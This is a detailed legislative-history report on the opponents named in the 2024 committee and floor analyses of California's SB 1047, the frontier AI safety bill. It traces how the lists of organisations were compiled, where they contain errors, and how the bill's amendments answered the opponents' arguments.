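# Opponents listed in the 2024 legislative analyses of California's SB 1047

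## SB 1047 and how California records a bill's opponents

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

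Legislative staff wrote twelve analyses of the bill. Some are committee analyses, written before a committee hears a bill, and the rest are floor analyses, written for a vote of the whole Senate or Assembly. Most end with the names of supporters and opponents. An organisation or person under the heading "Opposition" is a listed opponent. These lists are official and dated, and they are a fair first approximation of everyone who opposed the bill, but their reliability depends on how the names got there.

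### What the bill required

The duties fell on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and that computing power cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, that is, training it further on additional data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the $100 million minimum would stay, adjusted for inflation. One of the bill's sponsors wrote that models of this size did not yet publicly exist, so the duties would at first have reached very few companies.

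Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to set up cybersecurity protections, be able to shut the model down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure. These requirements were meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such a harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General, who could sue. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for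 a repeat violation.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means that they promoted it from outside the Legislature. The last also appears as "Economic Security Project Action" in the analyses' lists and as "Economic Security Action California" in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Opponents could also be listed under more than one name.

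### The twelve analyses

Each committee analysis has a filing date and a hearing date, which is printed at the top, and citations mix them up. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's "1 July" and "2 July" analyses are the same document, filed on 1 July for a hearing on 2 July. The filing dates below come from the bill-tracking site BillSponsor's page *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The official copies are on the Legislature's bill-information site, and *SB 1047* (2024), a page by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, reproduces much of their text along with the votes. The version column gives the latest text in print when the committee or house took up the bill.

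| Analysis | Filed (2024) | Bill version | Hearing or floor vote | Result | List of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | 29 March | 20 March | 2 April | 9–0 | Yes |
| Senate Governmental Organization | 19 April | 16 April | 23 April | 11–0 | Yes |
| Senate Appropriations | 3 May | 30 April | 6 May | To suspense file | No |
| Senate Appropriations | 16 May | 30 April | 16 May | 5–0 | No |
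| Senate floor | 20 May | 16 May | 21 May | 32–1 | Yes |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 17 June | 5 June | 18 June | 8–0 | Yes |
| Assembly Judiciary | 1 July | 20 June | 2 July | 9–1 | Yes |
| Assembly Appropriations | 5 August | 3 July | 7 and 15 August | To suspense file, then 11–3 | No |
| Assembly floor | 21 August | 19 August | None on this version | Amended again 22 August | No |
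| Assembly floor | 23 August | 22 August | 28 August | 48–16 | No |
| Senate floor | 28 August | 22 August | 29 August | 30–9 | Yes |
| Senate floor | 10 October | 3 September (enrolled) | None | Filed after the veto | Yes |

The Appropriations committees review what a bill would cost the state and hold costly bills in the suspense file until they decide on them all at once. They customarily leave the listing of supporters and opponents to the policy committees' analyses. The two Assembly floor analyses quote a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's largest business lobby, but include no list of opponents.

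The version column does not show that staff of the Assembly's Privacy and Judiciary committees both analysed the bill "as proposed to be amended", meaning that they summarised changes the committee was about to adopt. The people listed at the end had written about the printed text or an older one. So an opponent listed on 1 July had not necessarily taken a view on the version of the bill described in the same document.

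The quotations in an analysis can also be out of date. Both Assembly floor analyses quote the Chamber's warning of "potential criminal liability", although the amendments of 19 August had already removed the requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Staff apparently copied the passage from an earlier letter.

### How a name gets onto a list

The record of a bill's opponents starts with position letters. An organisation writes to the committee that will hear the bill, giving the bill number and saying whether it supports or opposes the bill. Advocates normally submit these letters through the Legislature's online portal, which delivers them to the committee and the bill's author.

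The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *June 18, 2024 Hearing Agenda* (2024) set a deadline for letters of noon on Tuesday 11 June, a week before the hearing. That hearing dealt with other bills, but the same committee had heard SB 1047 on 2 April. If the committee applied the same interval then, letters were due on 26 March, six days after Wiener had amended the bill. An association that needed its members' approval before taking a position would have had little time to get it.

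Staff then read the letters, sort the senders under headings and file the analysis. The committee analyses of SB 1047 came out on the day of the hearing or up to four days before it.

At a hearing, a few main witnesses speak for and against a bill, and anyone else who wants to go on record lines up at the microphone to give a name, an affiliation and a position. The analysis is already out by then, so its list cannot include a position first stated at the microphone. The hearing video records that position, but the speaker would ordinarily also have to send a letter to appear in a later analysis. The lists are therefore best read as records of who sent letters, and they can miss people who stated their position only in person.

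Senate floor analyses also give a verified date beside each list, the day staff last checked the names. That date is 28 August for the analysis filed that night and 7 October for the one filed on 10 October. A consultant of the Senate Judiciary Committee prepared both, while staff of the Assembly's privacy committee prepared the Assembly's floor analyses. Each house thus seems to work from its own file of letters, which would explain why some names on the Assembly Judiciary list of July are missing from the Senate list of August. Those organisations may have dropped their opposition, or they may never have written to the Senate.

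### Degrees of opposition

The Assembly Judiciary analysis of 1 July lists positions under five headings: Support, Support if Amended, Opposition, Oppose Unless Amended, and Concerns. "Oppose Unless Amended" means that an organisation opposes the bill but would withdraw its opposition if the bill's author made the changes it had requested. "Concerns" is a weaker position, taken by organisations that object to parts of the bill but don't ask members to vote against it.

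The late Senate floor analyses have only two headings, Support and Opposition, with none for positions in between. In July, four organisations were listed under Oppose Unless Amended, including Google and a nonprofit called Q8 Empowering Change. The Senate list of 28 August omits Google and two of the others, and places Q8 under Opposition. The list doesn't show whether Q8 had hardened its position or staff put it there because there was no closer heading.

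Secondary sources simplify these positions further. CalMatters' table of positions has only two values, support and against. It lists Meta as against the bill, although the Assembly committee had listed the company under Concerns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wanted amendments before it would back the bill, appears as a supporter. Counts from the table therefore overstate how many organizations were firmly committed on each side. The table also omits individuals, whereas the Senate's August list includes the mayor of San Francisco.

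### Staff can reset, correct and misprint a list

Staff have no permanent register of opponents, so they rebuild these lists for each analysis and can leave out earlier letters. The clearest case from 2024 is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a housing bill, *SB 393 (Glazer)* (2024). The bill's author had replaced its entire content on 3 June, and staff announced that they would count only letters received after that date. They entered "None received" under "Opposition", but wrote more exactly in the summary that no opposition was "timely submitted". Opponents could therefore have sent letters against the earlier text, or late letters against the new one, without being listed.

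SB 1047 went through ten amended versions. According to the Senate floor analysis of 28 August, the Assembly's changes "drastically narrow" what developers had to do. Many of the opponents listed in July are also on the August list. The list does not record whether they wrote again, so some of that opposition may have been to a stricter bill.

Staff also fix mistakes. On its agenda for 18 June, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that it had updated its analysis of AB 1979, a bill on doxing (publishing someone's personal details in order to harm them), because the first version had listed a supporter as a sponsor. In this case the committee specified what it had changed and gave the time of the change to the minute.

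CalMatters reproduces two texts of the Assembly Judiciary analysis of SB 1047, both for the hearing of 2 July. In what appears to be the earlier one, staff described Microsoft, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley AI Research Lab as opponents and attributed arguments to them. The narrative in the other text omits all three without explanation. The formal list at the end is the same in both texts and includes none of the three. The revision also mistakenly attributes to Q8 Empowering Change criticisms that the first text attributes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Staff described Q8 as a conditional supporter in the narrative but as a conditional opponent in the list.

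For counting opponents, the list is a safer guide than the prose around it, which also goes out of date. In March, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* described the opposition as the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and "a coalition of industry associations". The same description reappears in the Senate floor analysis of 28 August, above a list of about 160 opponents.

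The lists have errors of their own:

- In July, Assembly Judiciary staff entered at least four trade associations twice, three of them once with "and" and once with an ampersand. Anyone who counts lines gets too high a number.
- On the supporters' side of the same document, one laboratory appears under two spellings.
- The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce is both a supporter and an opponent in the Senate floor analysis of 28 August. It is still both in October, after staff had verified the names again.

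A handful of duplicates among 160 names hardly changes the overall picture of the opposition, but it matters more for claims about a particular organisation, where a single line in the list may be the only evidence.

### What a listing leaves out

A listing doesn't show how much an opponent spent. A company that spent heavily against the bill gets the same single line as a startup that signed one letter. California records lobbying payments separately, in reports filed with the Secretary of State.

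The list under "Opposition" also doesn't show how strongly each group opposed the bill. In a letter for the Assembly floor vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies wrote that they "STRONGLY OPPOSE" the bill and that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. That was useful to a legislator wondering whether one more amendment would win these groups over.

A reader also can't see who wrote the letter. The Chamber's was a coalition letter sent in the name of several organisations. Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies, wrote on behalf of dozens of AI startups. Supporters also wrote jointly, and the earlier text of the Assembly Judiciary analysis names 33 organisations behind a single letter. Each organisation chose to sign, so 33 signatures count for more than one. But they are not independent judgements of the bill, and a long list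 may reflect the work of one well-connected organiser.

An organization's absence from a list of positions on a bill is hard to interpret. In August 2024, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill. The Assembly Judiciary list includes Google as a conditional opponent and Meta as having concerns, but it does not include Microsoft.

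## Trade associations on the lists, March to June 2024

### Nine names in the Senate

The first opponents of SB 1047 on record were nine trade associations, which lobby on behalf of their member companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed them in its analysis of 29 March:

- Association of National Advertisers: companies that buy advertising
- California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber): businesses of all kinds in the state
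- California Manufacturers and Technology Association: manufacturers and technology firms in the state
- Chamber of Progress: technology companies
- Civil Justice Association of California: businesses and professional groups that want limits on lawsuits
- Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA): computer, internet and telecommunications companies
- Insights Association: market research and data analytics firms
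- Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA): software, data and publishing companies
- TechNet: technology companies, through their senior executives

The nine listed opponents sent only two letters. Chamber of Progress wrote its own, and the other eight signed a coalition letter dated 26 March, which CCIA (2024) put on its website. Ronak Daylami, a lobbyist at CalChamber, wrote it on their behalf. No AI developer was listed in its own name. The same analysis lists 41 supporters, including the three sponsors, but comparing the two counts is of limited use because one trade association can represent hundreds of companies.

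The Senate floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, lists the same nine opponents, verified as of 17 May. The only difference from the March lists is that the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce had joined the supporters.

The list of opponents in the floor analysis of 17 May omits the California Land Title Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Both had signed a new letter that CalChamber's coalition sent to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May. SIIA (2024) published the letter, which has ten signers, including these two new ones. They were probably left off the list because CalChamber copied the letter to the Appropriations consultant, while a Judiciary consultant prepared the floor analysis. At least eleven organisations had therefore opposed the bill in writing before the Senate voted on it.

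### Ten additions in the Assembly

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard the bill on 18 June. Its analysis lists 19 opponents: the nine listed in the Senate and ten more.

Two of the ten have ties to the technology industry. They are the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics makers, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents employers in the region. Three represent small or local businesses in general: the National Federation of Independent Business, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses. The remaining five are a long way from AI development:

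- the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance (fuel suppliers and convenience shops)
- the California Land Title Association (title insurers)
- the Flasher Barricade Association (suppliers of barriers and warning lights for roadworks)
- Acclamation Insurance Management Services and Allied Managed Care, two companies that help to administer insurance claims

A supplier of road barriers is unlikely to train a $100 million AI model. Most of these associations were most likely listed because they signed CalChamber's letter. The land title association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group certainly signed the letter of 8 May, but the evidence for the other eight is indirect. Assembly staff quoted only two opposition letters, one from Chamber of Progress and one that CalChamber wrote "on behalf of a coalition of trade associations". That CalChamber letter was written after the 8 May one, since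 it discusses later amendments, but staff did not name its signers. Some of the eight may have written separately.

The analysis listed two more organisations under "Oppose Unless Amended": BSA the Software Alliance, which represents makers of business software, and California Life Sciences, which represents biotechnology companies. It doesn't record what changes they wanted.

All nine opponents on the Senate's list also appear on the Assembly's June list. Five supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, are missing from the June list but return in July, so a group's absence from one list is weak evidence that it changed its position.

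### Imagined threats and entrenched incumbents

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, nine days before Wiener amended the bill into the version the committee analysed. It objected to regulating model developers instead of the people who misuse models. It wrote that developers would have to guard against "imagined threats of machines run amok" that had "no basis in reality".

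Senate staff rejected the charge that the threats were fantasy. They pointed to the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. They also quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, in support of the bill. This was a good answer, since the heads of the companies most affected had publicly taken the threats seriously, but it left open how likely the harms were. Wiener's own claim was fairly modest. He said safety testing suggested that existing models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so it was prudent to test much larger ones.

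The other main argument in the Chamber of Progress letter was that the bill would hurt competition. The bill put most of its duties on developers of "non-derivative" models, those not built on an existing model, so a company could avoid those duties by adapting an incumbent's model instead of training a rival from scratch. Chamber of Progress expected this to reduce the number of new models and entrench the largest developers.

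Wiener replied that the duties would reach only a handful of developers, whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that the vast majority of startups would face none. His reply addresses ordinary startups but not a new company trying to compete at the frontier, although a company that can spend $100 million on one model is not a typical startup. The cost figure was also only a description at this stage, because the March text set a threshold of computing power but no minimum cost.

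One of the sponsors, Economic Security California Action, thought the bill would help competition. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others. The bill would therefore have required cloud providers and developers of covered models to publish their prices and not to discriminate unlawfully. It would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which Chamber of Progress praised in the same letter.

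### Federal rules and the catch-22

CalChamber's coalition agreed that AI should be safe but wanted the federal government to regulate it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order already required developers of high-risk models to notify the government and share test results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing testing guidelines. The coalition argued that separate California rules would add costs and confusion without making anyone safer.

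Senate staff answered that the bill used the same threshold of computing power as the executive order, and that leading developers had already promised the White House similar safeguards. But the order mainly required reporting, while SB 1047 told developers what they had to do before training and release, so the coalition was right that the bill went further. The main disagreement was about whether California should wait for federal action. Wiener doubted that Congress and the White House would act together, and thought that California had to act.

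The coalition's most concrete objection concerned timing. Under the March text, a developer had to decide before training a covered model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required the developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone create a biological weapon. The coalition pointed out that a developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it. It argued that requiring the determination first created a "perpetual catch-22" in which nobody could ever start training.

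Senate staff said that the coalition had misread the bill. It only required a developer to assess whether it could make the determination, and staff expected that most could not. Those developers could still train their models once they had the required safeguards in place. The bill's text supports the staff's reading, although a separate rule did forbid developers to begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

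On 16 April Wiener replaced the positive safety determination with an optional "limited duty exemption". In its letter of 8 May the coalition called this "a distinction without a difference", because a developer without the exemption faced the same requirements as before. The letter did not repeat the catch-22 argument, and its new complaint makes sense only if a developer without the exemption could still train a model, as Senate staff had said. But the CalChamber letter that Assembly staff quoted in June repeated the catch-22 argument, with "limited duty exemption" in place of the old term.

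Assembly staff agreed with CalChamber that the bill put developers "in an impossible position" by asking them to assess a model that did not exist yet, and proposed abolishing the exemption. They added that if models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. As a result, every developer of a covered model had to adopt safeguards and assess the model's risks, an outcome CalChamber probably did not want.

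Daylami, who wrote for the coalition, had been this committee's chief consultant before she joined CalChamber in 2022, according to her biography on the CalChamber news site.

### Which objections the amendments met

Wiener and the committees amended the bill repeatedly between March and June. The 20 March version included a concession that the original bill lacked. A developer that made a good-faith mistake about a model's safety would count as compliant if it reported the mistake promptly and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The April amendments changed the safety determination and the enforcement rules. In May Wiener cut some tasks of the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen developers. The 5 June version narrowed the definition of a covered model. The Assembly privacy committee's amendments were printed on 20 June.

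The table compares the main objections in the coalition's March letter with the bill as it stood on 20 June.

| Coalition's objection | Bill on 20 June | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vague comparisons of performance decide which models are covered | No such comparison; over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, with a separate threshold for fine-tuned models | Met |
| Developers must follow undefined "industry best practices" | Developers must consider guidance from the Division, NIST and reputable standards bodies | Largely met |
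| Developers must report "unsafe" behaviour, which the bill does not define, even in others' copies | Incidents must demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm; only copies the developer controls count | Largely met |
| The shutdown duty prevents open-source release | Shutdown covers only the copies and adapted versions the developer controls | Largely met |
| Developers must certify safety before training | No such certification; safeguards for every covered model | Met, but with more duties |
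| Developers are liable for what others do with their models | Developers still responsible for many adapted versions | Mostly unmet |
| The Division has too broad a remit | Fewer minor tasks, but power over thresholds and auditors | Unmet |
| Penalties are too harsh and may be criminal | Same fines; perjury applies to more certifications | Unmet |
| Regulation should be federal | No change | Unmet |

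Senate staff had agreed with some of these points early on. They wrote that the definition of a covered model lacked clarity, and asked who would decide which benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) counted. They found the rules on guidance arguably too vague. Wiener promised to work on both. The 5 June version dropped the comparison with other models and required a training cost above $100 million, which made Wiener's assurance to startups part of the definition.

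Two rounds of amendments narrowed the shutdown rule. In March it covered all copies of a model on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which worried developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The version of 5 June excluded models released under standard open-source terms, but CalChamber found the wording hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The committee's amendments instead limited the duty to versions that the developer controls. Staff told the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

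The committee also dropped the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Instead, developers had to take reasonable measures to prevent such risks.

The bill's penalties, however, expanded in April. Early that month, only the pre-training determination was subject to prosecution for perjury. Senate Judiciary staff had suggested treating the later certifications the same way, and by 30 April the post-training and annual certifications were also covered. Appropriations staff estimated what it might cost counties to jail people for perjury under the bill. CalChamber's warning about criminal liability was therefore accurate that spring. The April amendments also allowed punitive damages, but they made lawsuits by the Attorney General optional rather than mandatory.

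The Frontier Model Division's duties changed, and the new ones were more important than those it lost. By June it no longer had to run confidential forums for developers or advise the Legislature. The Assembly committee then gave it the power to change the computing thresholds from 2027 and to accredit auditors, and put it under a five-member board with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. The power to change the thresholds addressed the coalition's complaint in March that any fixed threshold would soon be obsolete, but it went to the kind of regulator the coalition didn't want. The coalition had also warned the Senate Appropriations Committee that the bill would cost tens of millions of dollars. The Department of Technology estimated that the Division and CalCompute together would cost over $7 million at the start and over $9 million a year, which would pass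 $20 million within two years.

Audits were the largest new duty. The 5 June version included an optional scheme to accredit auditors. From 2028, the committee's amendments would require a developer to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. No opponent had asked for this. The Future of Life Institute, a supporter, had asked in the spring for independent audits or inspections by the Division, and Senate staff had also raised the idea.

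The committee tightened several other rules:

- **Release:** The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Staff worried that this only required an effort, and replaced it with a plain prohibition.
- **Copies:** A developer could have copied its own model to other hardware and claimed that the copy was a "derivative", exempt from most of the bill. The amendments made developers responsible for such copies.
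- **Harms:** The bill had counted a harm only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Staff noted that this might excuse a robot that stabbed people, since its maker could have used a knife. The amendments excluded only harms from information that was already public.

The committee's staff came close to agreeing with the opponents about liability for other people's changes to a model. Under the amendments, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its responsible developer only if the fine-tuning reached a threshold of computing power, set at nearly a third of the minimum for training a covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer had to guard against the risks, which staff doubted was possible. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI's own guidance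 that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A user could therefore alter a model substantially with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to become responsible for it. The committee still kept the threshold and left the Division to adjust it from 2027.

CalChamber had become slightly more positive by June. In May its coalition wrote that none of the recent changes eased its concerns. In the letter Assembly staff quoted, CalChamber credited Wiener with "important steps in responding to the open-source community", but still thought the bill made AI business too risky in California. CalChamber wrote that letter before the committee made audits mandatory and ended the exemption.

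## Startups, policy institutes and a mayor on the lists, July to October 2024

### The startups' letter

In the two weeks between the Assembly's privacy and judiciary analyses, the number of listed opponents rose from 19 to 173. The Judiciary Committee's list of 1 July, which CalMatters reproduces, has 178 lines because five organisations appear twice. It includes all 19 opponents from June, and most of the 154 new names are young companies. Staff listed no individuals as opponents, though they recorded "one individual" in support.

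Nearly all the startups probably came from one letter, since none of them was on the list of 17 June and over 130 were on the list of 1 July. On 21 June Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Y Combinator had written to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. The letter was Y Combinator's first public statement on the bill. Geek News Central's repost of the article, *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), put the number of founders who signed at more than 140, while The Markup later put it at more than 130.

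It's less clear how many of them were Y Combinator's own companies. Judiciary staff wrote only that Y Combinator spoke for "dozens of AI startups" and did not record who had invested in each company. Only 16 of the companies have "AI" in their names. Others sell ordinary software, such as Rippling for payroll, Poll Everywhere for audience polls and Storyworth for family memoirs. Few if any of them were likely to spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill mattered to them mainly through the larger models they built on.

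Y Combinator liked two parts of the bill, CalCompute and the rules against anticompetitive pricing. Its main objection, which CalChamber had also made, was that the people who misuse a model should be responsible for the misuse, not the model's developer. It also called the threshold of 10^26 operations arbitrary and warned that the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source AI. In a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, it added that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", because the bill required them to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

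Some of this was overstated. Perjury normally requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not ordinarily count. Amendments printed on 20 June, a day before Politico's report, had already limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, and the founders were probably objecting to the older text when they signed. Y Combinator also feared that the bill could apply to Google's search algorithm, although it covered only models trained with over $100 million of computing power.

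The complaint about the threshold was stronger, because the privacy committee's staff had conceded in the Assembly's June analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless and that models trained with a tenth as many might one day be dangerous. Their answer was to let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July, in a letter that the bill's campaign site titled *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He complained about what they had told founders and the public in letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website.

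### Policy institutes and conditional opponents

Eight policy institutes and advocacy groups also joined the list between 17 June and 1 July:

- Abundance Institute
- ALEC Action, the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators
- American Consumer Institute
- Center for Data Innovation
- Competitive Enterprise Institute
- Digital First Project
- International Center for Law & Economics
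- R Street Institute

Most of the policy institutes favour free markets and light regulation, and most work on national policy rather than on California. Several were probably listed because they signed another joint letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which was public by 23 June. The signatories asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it, and argued that it would make California an outlier in American AI policy.

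A few organisations wanted narrower regulation. California Life Sciences, a conditional opponent, sought a healthcare exemption from the shutdown requirement because hospitals use AI in diagnosis and patient monitoring, and a sudden shutdown could disrupt care. BSA the Software Alliance wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and controls for critical infrastructure, instead of the models themselves. Judiciary staff described BSA's request in their analysis but left BSA off their list, although the privacy committee had listed it as a conditional opponent two weeks earlier.

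### What the July and August amendments changed

The Judiciary Committee's amendments, printed on 3 July, mostly concerned enforcement. They spelled out which acts were unlawful and allowed the Labor Commissioner to sue over violations of the whistleblower rules. They also let employees report a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law.

Developers gained most from a narrower definition of critical harm. A cyberattack counted only if the model had provided precise instructions for it. If someone combined a covered model with other software, the resulting harm counted only if the model had materially contributed to it. The committee also required a yearly audit instead of a certificate from an accredited auditor before release. But it kept the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division.

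The Assembly Appropriations analysis of 5 August deals mainly with costs and neither lists opponents nor summarises their arguments. The Government Operations Agency expected the Division and its board to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, while the state faced a structural deficit of tens of billions of dollars. On 15 August the committee passed the bill with amendments, printed on 19 August, that abolished the Division. The table compares the July version of the bill with the amended August version.

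| Subject | 3 July | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board approves the Government Operations Agency's rules |
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement to the Attorney General, without perjury |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harms |
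| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
| Penalties of 10 or 30 percent of training cost | Any violation | Violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered only if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million |
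| First yearly audit | 2028 | 2026 |
| CalCompute | Consultants commissioned to create the cluster | A consortium to plan it |

Most of these changes favoured the opponents, and removing the perjury provision met one of the startups' main complaints. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the new $10 million minimum would have no effect until computing prices had fallen by about two-thirds.

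Audits, by contrast, would start two years earlier. Developers would also have to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports, whereas the July version had them send the protocols to the Division. The later version also reduced CalCompute, which Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress had both praised, to a plan.

The amendments of 22 August appear to have been minor. The main addition Assembly staff described was a set of qualifications for board members. In the same analysis, staff added an assurance that the bill did not impose strict liability (liability without fault) on developers for harms caused by third parties.

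### CalChamber's reply

In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* of 23 August, its coalition acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of the safety assessment, but still opposed the bill, arguing that clarifications could not repair its fundamental flaws. This was a harder line than in June, when CalChamber had credited Wiener with "important steps" on open source.

The main complaint was still that developers would be liable for what others do with a model. The coalition gave the example of a third party fine-tuning a model on chemical or nuclear weapons data that the original developer never used. It compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and holding the designer automatically liable if somebody did.

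The example was fair, because the original developer did remain responsible for models that others fine-tuned cheaply. The engine comparison went too far, because the bill required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, and not a guarantee. The coalition asked whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed if some possibility of catastrophe remained. In principle it could, since the bill prohibited release only when the risk was unreasonable. But no court had applied that standard to an AI-assisted weapons attack, so developers would have been unsure what it required of them.

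Other objections in the alert were weaker:

- The coalition warned that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign would have had to cause mass casualties, $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure or something comparably grave.
- It criticised a rule that data centres must predict whether a customer intends to "deploy" a covered model. The Assembly's privacy committee had changed "deploy" to "train" in June, so CalChamber was quoting wording two months out of date.

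The coalition also argued that the bill should define covered models by what they can do, because cheaper models could cause the same harms and would escape regulation. This was probably its best point. Governor Newsom similarly wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. But the coalition's argument fits poorly with its other complaints, since covering dangerous smaller models would have meant regulating more companies.

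### Who was on the August list

The Senate floor analysis of 28 August lists 159 opponents. The table groups the names on every list by type. The grouping is approximate because the analyses don't describe the opponents. "Double" and "Double Finance" may be the same company.

| Group | Senate, March to May | Assembly Privacy, 17 June | Assembly Judiciary, 1 July | Senate floor, 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
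| The nine original trade associations | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| The ten added in June | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Other local business groups | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Startups and other companies | 0 | 0 | 134 | 132 |
| Investors | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Policy institutes and advocacy groups | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Context Fund and Q8 Empowering Change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Public officials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **19** | **173** | **159** |

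Companies make up 83 percent of the August list, and most of them probably got on it by signing Y Combinator's letter. The four investors on the list are Y Combinator and the smaller funds 8VDX, Orange Collective and Sterling Road.

London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, is the only individual on the list. Wiener, whose bill she opposed, represented San Francisco in the Senate. Staff listed Breed by name and office, so the entry reflects her position and not necessarily the city's.

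No academics are on the list, although CalChamber (2024) reported on 9 August that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had sent letters opposing the bill.

### Why sixteen opponents disappeared

Only Breed and Q8 Empowering Change joined the opponents between the Assembly's July list and the Senate's August list, while sixteen names no longer appear. Eight of those had first been listed in June, including the National Federation of Independent Business, the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. The other eight are IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, the company EcomBack and five local business groups, including the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce. The Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group are the only June additions still on the August list.

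The sixteen are more likely missing because of record-keeping than because the August amendments won them over. None of them had ever been on a Senate list, and every opponent on the earlier Senate lists is still on the August one. Senate staff had also left out the land title association in May, although it had written to a Senate committee.

Some supporters on the Assembly's July list are also missing from the Senate's August list, including the California council of the Service Employees International Union, Consumer Watchdog, TechEquity, Chapman University and a company called Encultured AI. The bill might have lost both supporters and opponents because it was weakened, but that would mean all sixteen opponents, many of them probably in CalChamber's coalition, dropped out quietly while CalChamber was insisting that no amendment could fix the bill.

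The two houses' records overlapped. Y Combinator addressed its letter to two Assembly members, yet its startups appear on the Senate's list with the same odd formatting, such as "Sideguide Technologies INC (known As Firecrawl)". Staff in both houses probably used the same entries from the Legislature's online portal. Some letters may have gone only to the Assembly.

This doesn't explain every case. The Senate's August list includes 31 of the 33 organisations that signed one joint letter of support, but not Chapman University or Encultured AI. They may have asked staff to remove them, or staff may simply have left them out.

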